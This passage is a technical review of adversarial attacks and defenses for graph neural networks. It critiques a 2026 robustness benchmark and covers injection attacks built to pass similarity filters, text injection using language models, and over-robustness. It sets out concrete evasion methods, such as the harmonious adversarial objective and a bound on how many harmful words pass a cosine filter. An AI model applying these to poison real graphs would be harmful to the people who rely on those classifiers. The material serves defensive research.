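- 10 with the fewest neighbors
- 10 that the model classified with the widest margin
- 10 that it classified with the narrowest margin
- 10 at random

Each attack could change one to five edges per target, before or after training. The score is the misclassification rate, the share of the 50 targets that the model gets wrong after the attack. Each reported rate is an average over 15 runs, or 750 attacked targets.

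On the three citation graphs, GNNGuard was by far the best defense. Averaged over all seven attacks, with one changed edge per target, it misclassified 5.0% of the targets when the attack came after training and 5.9% when it came before, compared with 27.6% and 29.9% for an undefended GCN. With five changed edges per target, GNNGuard's average was only 17.6%.

### A score for nodes that were already right

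On Chameleon, GNNGuard's error rate was 0.00% for every attack and every number of edges. Ngo and colleagues found that it had pruned every edge in the graph, so a node's neighbors could no longer affect its prediction. All the targets had been classified correctly before the attacks, and their predictions didn't change.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 nodes in five equally large classes. One model uses the edges and classifies 600 nodes correctly, but an attack makes it misclassify a fifth of these. A second model ignores the edges and classifies 300 correctly. A third assigns every node to the same class.

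| Model | Correct before the attack | Misclassification rate | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the edges | 600 | 20% | 480 |
| Ignores the edges | 300 | 0% | 300 |
| Always gives the same class | 200 | 0% | 200 |

The benchmark's score ranks the first model last, although it is right most often even under attack. The quantity an owner cares about is roughly

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \approx \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{misclassification rate})$$

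This is only approximate for the benchmark, because its targets are not a random sample of the correctly classified nodes. But a misclassification rate alone leaves out the first factor. A features-only MLP would have a 0.00% misclassification rate under edge attacks on every graph in the benchmark, including Cora, and so would beat all nine defenses.

The same caution applies, less strongly, to GNNGuard's 5% on the citation graphs. In the studies discussed earlier, GNNGuard lost about 1 to 6.5 points of clean accuracy on Cora, so most of its robustness there is real. There is no such evidence for Chameleon. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by picking their targets at random, including nodes the model had misclassified.

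### GNNGuard's odd results on Squirrel

On Squirrel, GNNGuard misclassified 35.73% of the targets under five of the seven attacks, whether the attack used one, two or three edges and whether it came before or after training. At four and five edges, the rate changed for only one of these five attacks, falling to 34.80%. For every number of edges, the rate was 18.80% under Nettack and 22.13% under the newer attack GOttack.

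If the attacks were causing these errors, adding more edges should cause more of them. The flat rates suggest that GNNGuard ignored the added edges on Squirrel too and that the errors have another source. One possibility is that the model's state changed slightly between selecting the targets and scoring them. The rates also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Neither the 35.73% on Squirrel nor the 0.00% on Chameleon is good evidence of how robust GNNGuard is on that graph.

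A zero error rate can also appear on a homophilous graph. NoisyGNN, a defense that adds random noise inside the network, has an error rate of 0.00% on Pubmed under two gradient-based attacks, but Nettack makes it misclassify 60.5% of the targets with five edges. The two gradient-based attacks probably failed to run properly, because a defense that really stopped them would be unlikely to do so badly against Nettack.

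### Undefended models

The attacks work differently against the undefended GCN on the two kinds of graph. The table gives misclassification rates in percent for attacks made after training. FGA, the fast gradient attack, calculates how much each possible edge change would affect a substitute model's loss and makes the change with the largest effect. L¹D-RND is the benchmark's baseline.

| Attack | Cora, 1 edge | Cora, 5 edges | Squirrel, 1 edge | Squirrel, 5 edges | Chameleon, 1 edge | Chameleon, 5 edges |
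|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 63.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 32.1 | 24.9 | 71.5 | 21.9 | 66.5 |

Nettack is among the strongest attacks on Cora but barely affects a GCN on Squirrel. FGA makes the same GCN misclassify 62.4% of its targets with one edge. A researcher who tested a defense on Squirrel with Nettack alone would find it about 98% robust even if the defense did nothing.

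Nettack can still be strong on other graphs with little homophily. On FB100, it reduced a GCN's accuracy from 56% to zero, but it could change as many edges as each target had neighbors, whereas the limit here was five.

L¹D-RND is almost random. For each change, it adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the one with the most neighbors. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbors and cuts the link to the one with the largest total feature values in its surroundings. It uses no labels, gradients or substitute model, and on Cora it attacks 50 targets in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack. On the undefended models, it ranked last on the citation graphs, with an average rank of 6.27 out of 7, but second on Chameleon and Squirrel, with an average of 2.33.

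A version that only added edges often did as well as the full baseline or better, so much of the damage seems to come from linking targets to nodes with very many neighbors. This is surprising because the theorem by Zhu and colleagues predicts that partners with few neighbors do the most harm to their simplified network when there are five classes and the homophily ratio is close to chance. The results may differ from the prediction because the theorem assumes a plain average over neighbors, whereas tuning in the benchmark let a GCN combine them by sum, mean or maximum. Ngo and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their result is a reason not to assume that attacks work the same way on other graphs as on Cora.

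Across all seven attacks and both types of timing, one edge made undefended models misclassify 34.0% of targets on the heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on the citation graphs. With five edges, the rate was higher on the citation graphs, at 52.2% compared with 46.9% on the heterophilous graphs. These averages cover slightly different sets of models, because PNA was too slow to run on either heterophilous graph and GIN was too slow to run on Squirrel.

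### The other defenses

Besides GNNGuard, GCN-Jaccard and NoisyGNN, the benchmark includes six other defenses. GRAND randomly hides the features of some nodes, spreads the rest through the graph, and trains the model to give consistent predictions across several such versions. RUNG gives edges less weight, or none, when the features of their two nodes differ greatly, using a penalty designed to avoid the bias of earlier methods of this kind. GCORN keeps weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how much a small change in the input can grow. RobustGCN represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector and gives less weight to neighbors with high variance. ElasticGNN smooths the features of neighboring nodes but tolerates large differences across some edges. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its strongest components before training.

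The next table gives the misclassification rates in percent at one edge per target, averaged over the seven attacks. "Citation" is the average over Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, but it excludes Pubmed for GCORN and RUNG, which were too slow to run on it.

| Model | Citation, evasion | Squirrel, evasion | Chameleon, evasion | Citation, poisoning | Squirrel, poisoning | Chameleon, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
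| GCN, no defense | 27.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.9 | 41.6 | 43.8 |
| GNNGuard | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 23.0 | – | – | 26.6 | – | – |
| GRAND | 19.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 21.6 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 18.9 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| GCORN | 20.9 | 18.1 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| RobustGCN | 26.7 | 26.3 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.0 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 24.7 | 25.1 | 22.9 |
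| GARNET | 18.3 | 13.0 | 13.7 | 19.5 | 21.9 | 26.1 |
| NoisyGNN | 22.3 | 57.4 | 45.9 | 23.8 | 61.8 | 49.8 |

These numbers are the attacker's success rates. For example, RUNG's 1.65% on Squirrel is exactly the average of the seven misclassification rates that the paper lists for RUNG elsewhere. The paper itself misreads the numbers in places. It labels its summary of the defenses "average success rates" and adds that higher is better, which makes them sound like accuracy.

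One passage nevertheless treats a higher rate as a sign of a better defense. It describes GRAND as deteriorating sharply on heterophilous graphs because its rate drops from 19.05% to 3.33%, although the drop means that attacks succeed far less often. It calls RUNG unstable for the same reason, while another passage names RUNG the best defense on these graphs. It also counts GARNET's increase under poisoning, from 19.47% to 24.02%, as an improvement, although a higher rate is worse. The paper gives GRAND's drop as a "471.40% relative decrease", but a rate cannot fall by more than 100%, and the correct figure is about 83%.

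The same passage concludes that GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard both collapse under heterophily. The benchmark has no results for GCN-Jaccard on Chameleon or Squirrel because of an implementation error. The evidence for GNNGuard's collapse is the edges it deleted rather than its misclassification rates.

### RUNG's low error rates

When the attack came after training, RUNG had the lowest error rates among the defenses that Ngo and colleagues don't report as deleting the whole graph. It misclassified fewer than 2% of the targets with one edge and about 3.5% with five.

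RUNG also judges edges by how different their nodes are, and it may succeed on Chameleon and Squirrel because it removes or shrinks most edges, as GNNGuard does, and relies on each node's own features. That explanation is simpler than supposing that similarity-based filtering works better on these graphs. RUNG misclassified about 19% of its targets on Cora and Citeseer, where false edges stand out more clearly from genuine ones, and it would be strange for a filter to get better at finding attack edges where most genuine edges look suspicious too. The misclassification rates can't settle the question, but comparing RUNG's clean accuracy with an MLP's, or measuring the share of edge weight that survives, would.

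When the attack came before training, RUNG's rates rose to 12–14% and GRAND did better, with 9.5% on Squirrel and 4.8% on Chameleon. Part of RUNG's increase may come from retraining rather than the attack. Retraining on a slightly different graph can change the model's predictions for nodes it was unsure about, and the targets include the 10 nodes with the narrowest margins. Under Nettack, RUNG's poisoning rate on Squirrel was about 7% at every number of edges from one to five, which looks like a constant level of noise from retraining.

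### Are heterophilous graphs more resistant to attack?

Ngo and colleagues report that on the heterophilous graphs, defended models misclassified 16.1% of targets when the attack changed one edge and 23.3% when it changed five. On the citation graphs, the rates were 20.1% and 40.8%. The researchers suggest that heterophilous graphs are more resistant because neighboring nodes are less alike to begin with, so changes to the structure matter less.

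The gap at one edge depends on which defenses are averaged. The published averages of 16.1% and 20.1% leave out NoisyGNN, which does very badly on Chameleon and Squirrel. With NoisyGNN included, the averages are 20.8% on the heterophilous graphs and 20.5% on the citation graphs, so the gap nearly disappears.

Defenses that ignore edges also lower the average error rate. GNNGuard certainly ignores them on Chameleon, and the low, nearly flat error rates of GRAND and RUNG suggest that they mostly ignore edges on both graphs. Without these three and GCN-Jaccard, one edge makes the five remaining defenses misclassify 27.6% of targets on the heterophilous graphs and 23.0% on the citation graphs. This comparison is partly circular, because low error is one of the reasons for leaving out GRAND and RUNG. But the undefended models, none of which were left out, also did worse on the heterophilous graphs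 at one edge.

With five false edges, both defended and undefended models did better on the heterophilous graphs. A likely reason is that nodes in these graphs have more neighbors. By the benchmark's counts, the average node has about 4 neighbors in Cora, 32 in Chameleon and 83 in Squirrel. Five false edges more than double the neighborhood of a typical Cora paper but add only 6% to that of a typical Squirrel article.

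In the benchmark's results on Cora, the three strongest attacks made undefended models misclassify 88% of nodes with one neighbor, but only 6% of those with 14 neighbors and 18% of those with 15. Chameleon and Squirrel differ from the citation graphs in both homophily and density, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two protects their nodes. A fairer test would compare nodes with the same number of neighbors across graphs.

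### Duplicate nodes

A more basic problem with Chameleon and Squirrel is that both contain many duplicate nodes, as Platonov and colleagues (2023) found in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*. *Clarify Confused Nodes via Separated Learning* (2023) calls these structural duplicates and puts their share at almost 50%.

If two articles have the same links and the same class, and one is in the training set while the other is in the test set, a model can memorize the first article's links and recognize them in the second. It can then classify the test article correctly without learning how links relate to traffic in general. Models that take each node's full list of links as input, such as LINKX, benefit most.

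Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates, which drastically changed how the models ranked, and released the cleaned graphs. They also assembled several new heterophilous graphs, on which standard GNNs generally beat the models designed for heterophily. The original graphs are still widely used. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (September 2026) uses them for its main results because they are standard, and reports results on the cleaned versions in an appendix.

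The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues uses the original datasets. Its Squirrel has 5,201 nodes, whereas the cleaned version listed in *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) has 2,223. The duplicates also affect the attack results, because the attacks target nodes that the model classified correctly, and a node with a duplicate in the training set is more likely to be classified correctly.

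It is harder to tell whether the duplicates raise or lower the misclassification rates. A changed edge makes the target differ from its twin, so a prediction that depends on an exact match could easily fail, which would exaggerate the damage from the first edge. But a target with 80 links still shares nearly all of them with its twin after one change, which could protect it. Only repeating the attacks on the cleaned graphs would show which effect is larger.

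### What deleting every edge costs

The duplicates matter most for the third premise, that a model can do without the genuine edges it loses. This premise seems to fail badly on the original graphs, where Ma and colleagues' GCN beat an MLP by at least 20 points.

On the cleaned Squirrel, this advantage almost disappears. The handbook lists 37.3% accuracy for a GCN and 38.3% for a two-layer MLP, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With five classes, guessing would get about 20%. The cleaned graph's homophily ratio is 0.207, so it is only weakly heterophilous.

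A better model can still get something from the edges. The September 2026 paper gives these accuracies on the cleaned graphs, where ACM-GCN and GREAD are models designed to cope with heterophily:

| Model | Chameleon, cleaned | Squirrel, cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| ACM-GCN | 38.9% | 35.9% |
| GREAD | 44.0% | 41.0% |

GREAD beats the handbook's MLP by about 3 points on Squirrel. But the two papers trained their models differently, and their GCNs differ by 2.5 points. If we measure each model against the GCN from its own paper, GREAD leads the MLP by about 5 points.

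This makes the accuracy lost to pruning fairly small on the cleaned Squirrel. A plain GCN would lose nothing if all the edges were deleted. Replacing GREAD with an MLP would lose 3 to 5 points, the same loss as an attack that made GREAD misclassify roughly 7% to 13% of the nodes it had classified correctly. On the original graphs, one edge per target made undefended models misclassify 34% of their targets. If GREAD were anywhere near as vulnerable, and an attacker could reach a large share of the nodes, the MLP would be the safer choice.

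That conclusion is more a reason to reject Squirrel as a test than to credit GNNGuard. Squirrel's edges, like those in FB100 and Snap Patents, are not useful enough to show what a defense loses by deleting useful ones.

### Attacks that don't know the defense

The benchmark models an attacker who doesn't know which model or defense the owner uses. All but one of its attacks therefore work the same way against every defense. Ngo and colleagues state that attacks designed to get around a particular defense are outside their scope, though they cite work by Mujkanovic and colleagues in which such attacks did much more damage.

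The exception is PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack that they both transferred from a substitute GCN and ran directly against two defended models, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN. They describe the differences between the two versions as marginal. Against RobustGCN on Cora, the direct version was weaker at every number of edges from one to five. With one edge changed after training, it caused 27.7% misclassification, compared with 32.4% for the transferred version.

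An attacker with full access to a model can always try the edges found on a substitute model and use whichever set works better. So if a direct attack does worse than a transferred one, it has missed edges that are known to work. The small differences between the two versions are better evidence about this particular attack than about the robustness of the defenses.

They also leave out the most interesting cases, GNNGuard and RUNG. On Chameleon, GNNGuard differs slightly from an MLP, which never uses edges. GNNGuard checks each edge and would use it if the two nodes were similar enough. The attacks in the benchmark chose their edges without regard to this rule, and GNNGuard deleted all of them. An attacker who knew the rule could connect the target to a node of another class with similar features. As in the marketplace example, the filter might then keep the false edge and delete all the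 genuine ones.

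## Injected nodes that resemble their targets

To get past a similarity filter, an attacker needs a node that resembles the target but still pushes the target's prediction toward the wrong class. The graph may not contain such a node. In a graph injection attack, the attacker adds one, choosing its features and edges without changing existing ones. This is often easier than rewiring the graph, because anyone can upload a fake paper or open a fake account, but few people can change someone else's citations.

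Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, found that ordinary injection attacks fail against similarity-based defenses because the injected nodes look very different from their targets. They then designed attacks whose injected nodes resemble their targets. On Cora, the accuracy of the best similarity-based defense fell from 83.4% to 47.2%. Cora is strongly homophilous, so premise 1 fails here even though the graph suits the other two premises.

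In this setting, the owner trains a model on a clean graph and then classifies new nodes in a graph that the attacker has altered. The attacker can see the graph and the training labels but not the model, so they design attacks on a substitute GCN and transfer them to the owner's model. The attacker can inject only a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of edges and with feature values within the range found in the original graph.

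### Replacing an edge with a node

According to the paper's first theorem, when there is no defense, injection can do at least as much damage as rewiring without needing a larger budget. The theorem assumes a GNN with fixed weights and no nonlinearities, a graph without isolated nodes, and attackers who choose optimally.

The proof turns each added edge into an added node. Suppose a rewiring attack links the target u to a partner v. The injecting attacker creates a node w instead, links it to both u and v, and picks w's features so that the effect on u is exactly the same. For a network with one layer, these features are

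$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v+1}}\;X_v$$

Here d_v is the number of neighbors v had before the attack and 3 is the number w has, counting each node as its own neighbor. If v has five neighbors besides itself, d_v is 6 and w gets v's features multiplied by 0.65. The multiplier is at most 1 when v has at least one neighbor besides itself, so w's features stay within the allowed range. With these features, the injection attack does the same damage as the rewiring attack. The attacker can also adjust w's features further, which can only help, whereas v's features were fixed.

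The comparison of budgets somewhat favors injection, because one unit of the rewiring budget is a single edge, while one unit of the injection budget is a node, which has two edges in this proof and far more in the experiments. On Cora, the attacker could inject 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each, which increases the number of nodes by 2% and the number of edges by up to 23%.

### Why a mild threshold removes plain injected nodes

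The freedom to adjust features also makes injected nodes easy to spot. The attacker usually optimizes the features by gradient descent, in many small steps that each increase the model's error on the target. These steps raise the features typical of other classes and lower those typical of the target's class. Both changes reduce the cosine similarity between the injected node and the target, and the attack's objective does not limit the decline.

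The second theorem covers a defense that finds the lowest similarity between any two neighbors in the clean graph and deletes edges at or below that level. With this filter, an injection attack derived from a rewiring attack does no more damage than the original rewiring attack. For example, if all genuine neighbors have a positive similarity, a threshold of 0 deletes every injected node whose similarity to its target is negative.

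The theorem is limited because it assumes features that reveal the class perfectly. Any two nodes of different classes then have a cosine similarity of −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes, so the filter also deletes all the cross-class edges of a rewiring attack. The theorem therefore doesn't show that injection does less damage than rewiring when a filter is used. That claim rests on an experiment in which plain injection did little or no damage to GNNGuard, while rewiring still changed some of its predictions.

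### Node-level homophily and the new objective

An attacker doesn't know all the labels, so Chen and colleagues measure homophily from features. The node-level homophily of u is the similarity between its features and the combined features of its neighbors:

$$h_u = \text{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j\in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\,X_j$$

Here sim is usually cosine similarity, N(u) is the set of u's neighbors, and d is the number of neighbors a node has. This measure differs from the homophily ratio h. They also define an edge-level version, the cosine similarity between the two ends of an edge, but prefer the node-level one because it weights neighbors as a GCN does.

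Every graph has a distribution of node-level homophily. An attack is *homophily unnoticeable* if the distance between the distributions before and after the attack is below a chosen limit. It is hard to apply this as a strict rule during the attack, since deleting every connection that breaks it would delete all the injected edges. Chen and colleagues instead add a term to the attack's objective, which they call the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO):

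$$\min\; L_{\text{atk}} \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{inj}}} h_u$$

L_atk is the usual attack loss, which is lower when the model makes more errors, and V_inj is the set of injected nodes. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about similarity, and λ = 0 gives a plain injection attack.

For example, suppose each paper has two features, one for machine-learning vocabulary and one for biology vocabulary. Both are standardized and range from −5 to 5. To classify a paper, the model subtracts the biology feature from the machine-learning feature for that paper and each of its neighbors, then averages the results. If the average is positive, it classifies the paper as machine learning.

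| Node | Machine learning | Biology | Difference | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 2 | 2 | |
| Genuine neighbor 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Genuine neighbor 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Injected node, plain attack | −5 | 5 | −10 | −0.32 |
| Injected node, λ = 2 | −1 | 5 | −6 | 0.26 |

Before the attack, the average is 5 / 3 = 1.67. The plain injected node lowers it to −5 / 4 = −1.25, and an undefended model misclassifies the target. A filter that deletes edges with a similarity of 0.1 or less removes this node, and the average returns to 1.67. The other injected node passes the filter and lowers the average to −1 / 4 = −0.25, so the model still misclassifies the target.

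The value of λ determines which of these two nodes the attacker prefers. If an injected node's only neighbor is the target, its node-level homophily equals its similarity to the target. If L_atk is the target's average, the plain node scores −1.25 + 0.32λ and the similar one scores −0.25 − 0.26λ. The similar node has the lower score when λ exceeds about 1.7.

The similar node is also a weaker attack than the plain node. If the target had a third genuine neighbor with a difference of 2, the plain node would still cause an error in an undefended model, because the average would be −3 / 5 = −0.6. The similar node would not, because the average would be 1 / 5 = 0.2.

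### Results on homophilous graphs

Chen and colleagues tested five injection attacks, with and without the new term, on 38 models and six graphs. They built the models from GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT, GNNGuard, RobustGCN and RGAT, a version of GAT that ignores neighbors below a similarity threshold. All but three of the models have some defense. Many use layer normalization, which rescales each node's vector, or adversarial training, and many use both.

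The score for a group of models is the highest accuracy that any model in it keeps under the attack, so a successful attack has to lower the accuracy of every model in the group. This favors the owner over the attacker, because in practice the owner has to choose a defense without knowing which one will be most accurate under attack.

The next table gives the results for the strongest attack of each kind when every test node is a target. Computers is a co-purchasing network like Photo. The combined defenses use at least two protective measures, such as a filter and layer normalization.

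| Graph | Similarity-based, plain attack | Similarity-based, with HAO | Combined, plain attack | Combined, with HAO | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1% | 42.2% | 85.4% | 75.3% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.7% | 60.9% | 75.1% | 71.2% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 84.9% | 74.8% | 91.4% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 64.5% | 45.6% | 71.0% | 63.6% | 52.5% |

With the new term, the best similarity-based defense does worse than the MLP on all four graphs. The best combined defense still does better than the MLP, though by only half a point on Computers.

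The combined defenses do worse when the attacker concentrates on 800 chosen targets. On Computers, ogbn-arxiv and the academic network Aminer, the strongest attack pushed every combined defense below the MLP. On ogbn-arxiv, 120 injected nodes lowered the best combined defense to 39.5%, compared with the MLP's 52.5%. These nodes had up to 100 edges each, or up to 15 per target, which is about as many as the average paper in that graph has. On Reddit, where the average node has about 100 neighbors, the best combined defense kept 84.9%, well above the MLP's 70.7%.

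The next table shows where the robustness comes from by listing results for individual models on Cora under AGIA, the attack that caused the fall from 83.4% to 47.2%. AGIA uses gradients to choose both the edges and features of the injected nodes.

| Model | No attack | AGIA | AGIA with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 83.6% | 83.4% | 39.9% |
| RGAT | 85.7% | 79.0% | 47.2% |
| GNNGuard, layer normalization | 79.6% | 79.6% | 70.1% |
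| GNNGuard, adversarial training | 85.6% | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| GNNGuard, both | 83.5% | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| RobustGCN | 84.6% | 62.7% | 61.6% |
| GCN, both | 86.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| MLP | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |

The group score understates the damage to GNNGuard because the 83.4% is GNNGuard's accuracy and the 47.2% is RGAT's. GNNGuard's own accuracy fell by almost 44 points. Its filter provided nearly all of its protection against the plain attack, and once the filter failed, GNNGuard was much less accurate than a model without edges.

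But the filter still helps in the combined defenses. GNNGuard with layer normalization and adversarial training kept 75.3% accuracy, about 5 points more than a GCN with the same two additions. Layer normalization helped GNNGuard far more than adversarial training did, possibly because rescaling limits the influence of injected nodes with extreme values. Without adversarial training, though, layer normalization lowered clean accuracy by 4 points.

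These attacks are also transferred from a substitute GCN that has no filter, so the attacker raises the injected nodes' similarity without knowing the defense's threshold or whether the owner uses layer normalization. An attack optimized against a particular combined defense could do more damage, as adaptive attacks did against rewiring defenses.

### The cost of looking similar

Adding the similarity term makes an attack weaker against models that don't filter edges. Chen and colleagues call this effect slight for an undefended GCN, and they chose λ so that the term didn't weaken the attack on the substitute model. The attack lost more strength against some other models. On Cora, their MetaGIA attack lowered the accuracy of a GCN with layer normalization and adversarial training to 59.2% without the term, but only to 67.0% with it. RobustGCN's accuracy was 6 points higher when the attacker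 used the term.

Even so, an attacker who doesn't know the defense has good reason to include the term. The term weakens the attack by at most about 8 points against the stronger models that the paper lists for Cora, but strengthens it by more than 40 against GNNGuard. Averaged over all 38 models, accuracy on Cora under AGIA was 60.1% without the term and 53.8% with it. The filter may help an owner mainly by forcing attackers to use weaker nodes, as in the example with three genuine neighbors.

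### Homophily checks on heterophilous graphs

A check based on node-level homophily can work on a graph where most edges join different classes, provided that neighbors have similar features. Chen and colleagues report both measures for their graphs:

| Graph | Homophily ratio (labels) | Average node-level homophily (features) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Computers | 0.77 | 0.31 |
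| Chameleon | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Squirrel | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Chameleon has slightly higher node-level homophily than Cora, although its homophily ratio is much lower. This makes sense because two linked articles on related subjects can share much of their vocabulary and still differ in traffic, which determines their class.

On Chameleon, the similarity-based defenses had about 62% accuracy both before and after plain injection, compared with 50.2% for the MLP. They must have kept many useful edges, unlike GNNGuard in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which deleted all of them. Chen and colleagues used a low threshold of 0.05 on this graph. With the new term, the strongest attack lowered the defenses' accuracy to 36.9%. On Squirrel, their accuracy fell from 35.7% under the strongest plain attack to 31.5% with the new term, close to the MLP's 32.5%. Both graphs are the original versions, which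 contain duplicate nodes, so the clean accuracies are probably too high.

Neither graph covers the case where neighbors also have dissimilar features, as in the marketplace of buyers and sellers, where a similarity filter deleted the genuine edges and kept the harmful one. The definition of homophily unnoticeability counts a shift in either direction, and unusually high similarity would be suspicious in a graph whose neighbors are dissimilar. The new objective only pushes similarity up, so on a strongly heterophilous graph it could make injected nodes easier to notice. An attacker would need to match the graph's typical similarity instead of maximizing it.

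### When the right answer changes

An attack can look normal and still be an unfair test of a model if it changes the correct labels. In image classification, the usual requirement is that a person would still give the altered image the same label. Few people can judge whether a node's class has changed by looking at a large graph, so researchers instead limit the number of changed edges or preserve a property such as the distribution of neighbor counts. Chen and colleagues point out that shuffling features among the nodes preserves that distribution but completely changes the graph's meaning.

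Their own measure has a similar problem, according to Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They argue that nobody knows exactly how preserving homophily, or any other such property, relates to preserving a node's class. Their solution is to compare the model with a reference classifier that stands in for the truth. A changed graph counts as adversarial for a node only if all three of these conditions hold:

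- the model and the reference agree on the node before the attack
- the reference gives the node the same class after the attack
- the model gives it a different class after the attack

If the reference's prediction changes but the model's doesn't, the model is called *over-robust* at that node, because the evidence should have changed its prediction too.

Gosch and colleagues generate random graphs with two classes, normally distributed features and known edge probabilities, so they can calculate a node's most likely class and use it as a reliable reference. Suppose an edge is nine times as likely between nodes of the same class as between nodes of different classes. A target has three neighbors, all from class A, and its features favor A by 3 to 1. Each neighbor from A multiplies the odds of A by nine and each neighbor from B divides them by nine, if we ignore the small amount of evidence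 from missing edges.

| Edges added to class B | Odds of A to B | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2187 : 1 | A |
| 2 | 27 : 1 | A |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | A |
| 4 | 1 : 3 | B |

A model that switches to B after two edges has made a mistake, one that switches after four is right, and one that still predicts A is over-robust. A benchmark that allows four changes counts the correct model as a failure and the over-robust model as a success.

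Gosch and colleagues found that, for most nodes in their random graphs, the usual limits on edge changes allowed many graphs in which the node's most likely class had changed. All the GNNs they tested were over-robust, and they saw similar patterns on real graphs. The problem is worst for nodes with few neighbors, because a handful of changes can replace most of the neighborhood. Giving the models the training nodes' labels at prediction time considerably reduced over-robustness without lowering test accuracy or ordinary robustness.

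Under Gosch and colleagues' definition, a classifier that always gives the same answer can't have adversarial examples, but it can be over-robust. The same applies to the MLP under edge attacks and to GNNGuard on Chameleon in the 2026 benchmark.

Whether injection attacks on a real graph are valid depends on where the labels come from. A fake paper that cites a genuine one doesn't change the genuine paper's topic, so the attacks on Cora leave the true label unchanged. But if the owner has to infer the label from the graph, enough fake citations could make another topic the best guess. In other graphs, the label may depend on the edges, for instance if it records whether an account belongs to a spam network. In either case, feature similarity doesn't show whether an attack is valid, because the injected node with a similarity of 0.26 passes the filter whether or not it changes the most likely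 class.

### Injecting text instead of vectors

Most injection attacks set a node's feature vector directly. In practice, an attacker can upload a paper or a post, and the graph's owner decides how to convert the text into features. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, tried three ways of injecting text into Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

Their first method optimizes vectors and then uses a model to convert them into text. The text was incoherent, and its vector was often far from the intended one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.14 on Cora. Adding Chen and colleagues' homophily term raised the similarity to 0.67, because the term keeps the vectors closer to those of normal text. This made the attack stronger, and one version lowered a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 65.8%. Injecting the vectors directly lowered it to 31.1%.

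The second method prompts the language model GPT-3.5 to write papers that differ from their neighbors, belong to unrelated fields or mix several topics. The papers were readable but did little damage, and the GCN kept at least 80.8% accuracy on Cora.

The third method works best. It selects which words the text should include or exclude, then has a language model write a text that fits. When the GCN represented text as word counts, the method lowered its accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48%.

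Lei and colleagues also worked out how many harmful words such a text can contain and still pass a cosine filter. If the target has k words from the vocabulary, the injected text may have m, and the similarity must exceed c, the largest number of harmful words is

$$b_{\max} = \max\left(\left\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk}\right\rfloor,\, 0\right)$$

If a target has 20 words and an injected text has 25, a threshold of 0.1 requires only three shared words, so the other 22 can be harmful. A threshold of 0.5 still allows 13 harmful words. Typical thresholds are low, so this kind of filter is easy to satisfy.

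The words also have to form a plausible text, which is harder than passing the filter. To lower the accuracy of a GNNGuard variant by 10% on Cora and Citeseer, the attack needed nearly as many vocabulary words per text as the genuine text with the most, or more. The more words were required, the more of them the language models left out. Someone who reads the injected text may therefore notice an attack that passes a homophily check.

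### Answers from the defender's side

The owner can also change how text is converted into node features. When Lei and colleagues replaced word counts with vectors from a pretrained language model, the GCN's accuracy on Cora under the third attack method rose from about 48% to 78%. The attacker had chosen words based on word counts and couldn't foresee the change.

An owner can also have a language model classify each paper directly. On Cora, a language model given some labeled examples and the text of neighboring papers reached 79.5% without an attack and 72.7% with injected papers among the neighbors. With only the target's text, which no injected node can change, it scored 66.5%. On Pubmed, a language model given no labeled examples scored 89.8% with or without the neighbors, so an owner could leave them out. Classifying from the target's text alone is the features-only baseline with a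 much better model in place of the MLP. Language models stronger than those of 2024 would probably raise that baseline further and leave less for an attack on the edges to damage.

Another option is to train the model on attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) designed attacks for graph transformers, whose nodes can exchange information with all other nodes, not only their neighbors. The attacker knows the whole model. On tasks that classify entire graphs, injecting nodes and changing only 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. Training against these attacks made the models substantially more robust, and it doesn't require neighbors to be similar.

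Homophily checks have performed worse. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attackers who account for existing noticeability measures can score much lower on them while keeping most of the damage. *Devil's Hand* (2025) attacks systems that learn from graphs under local privacy protection, and reports no significant shift in node-level or edge-level similarity on any of its datasets.

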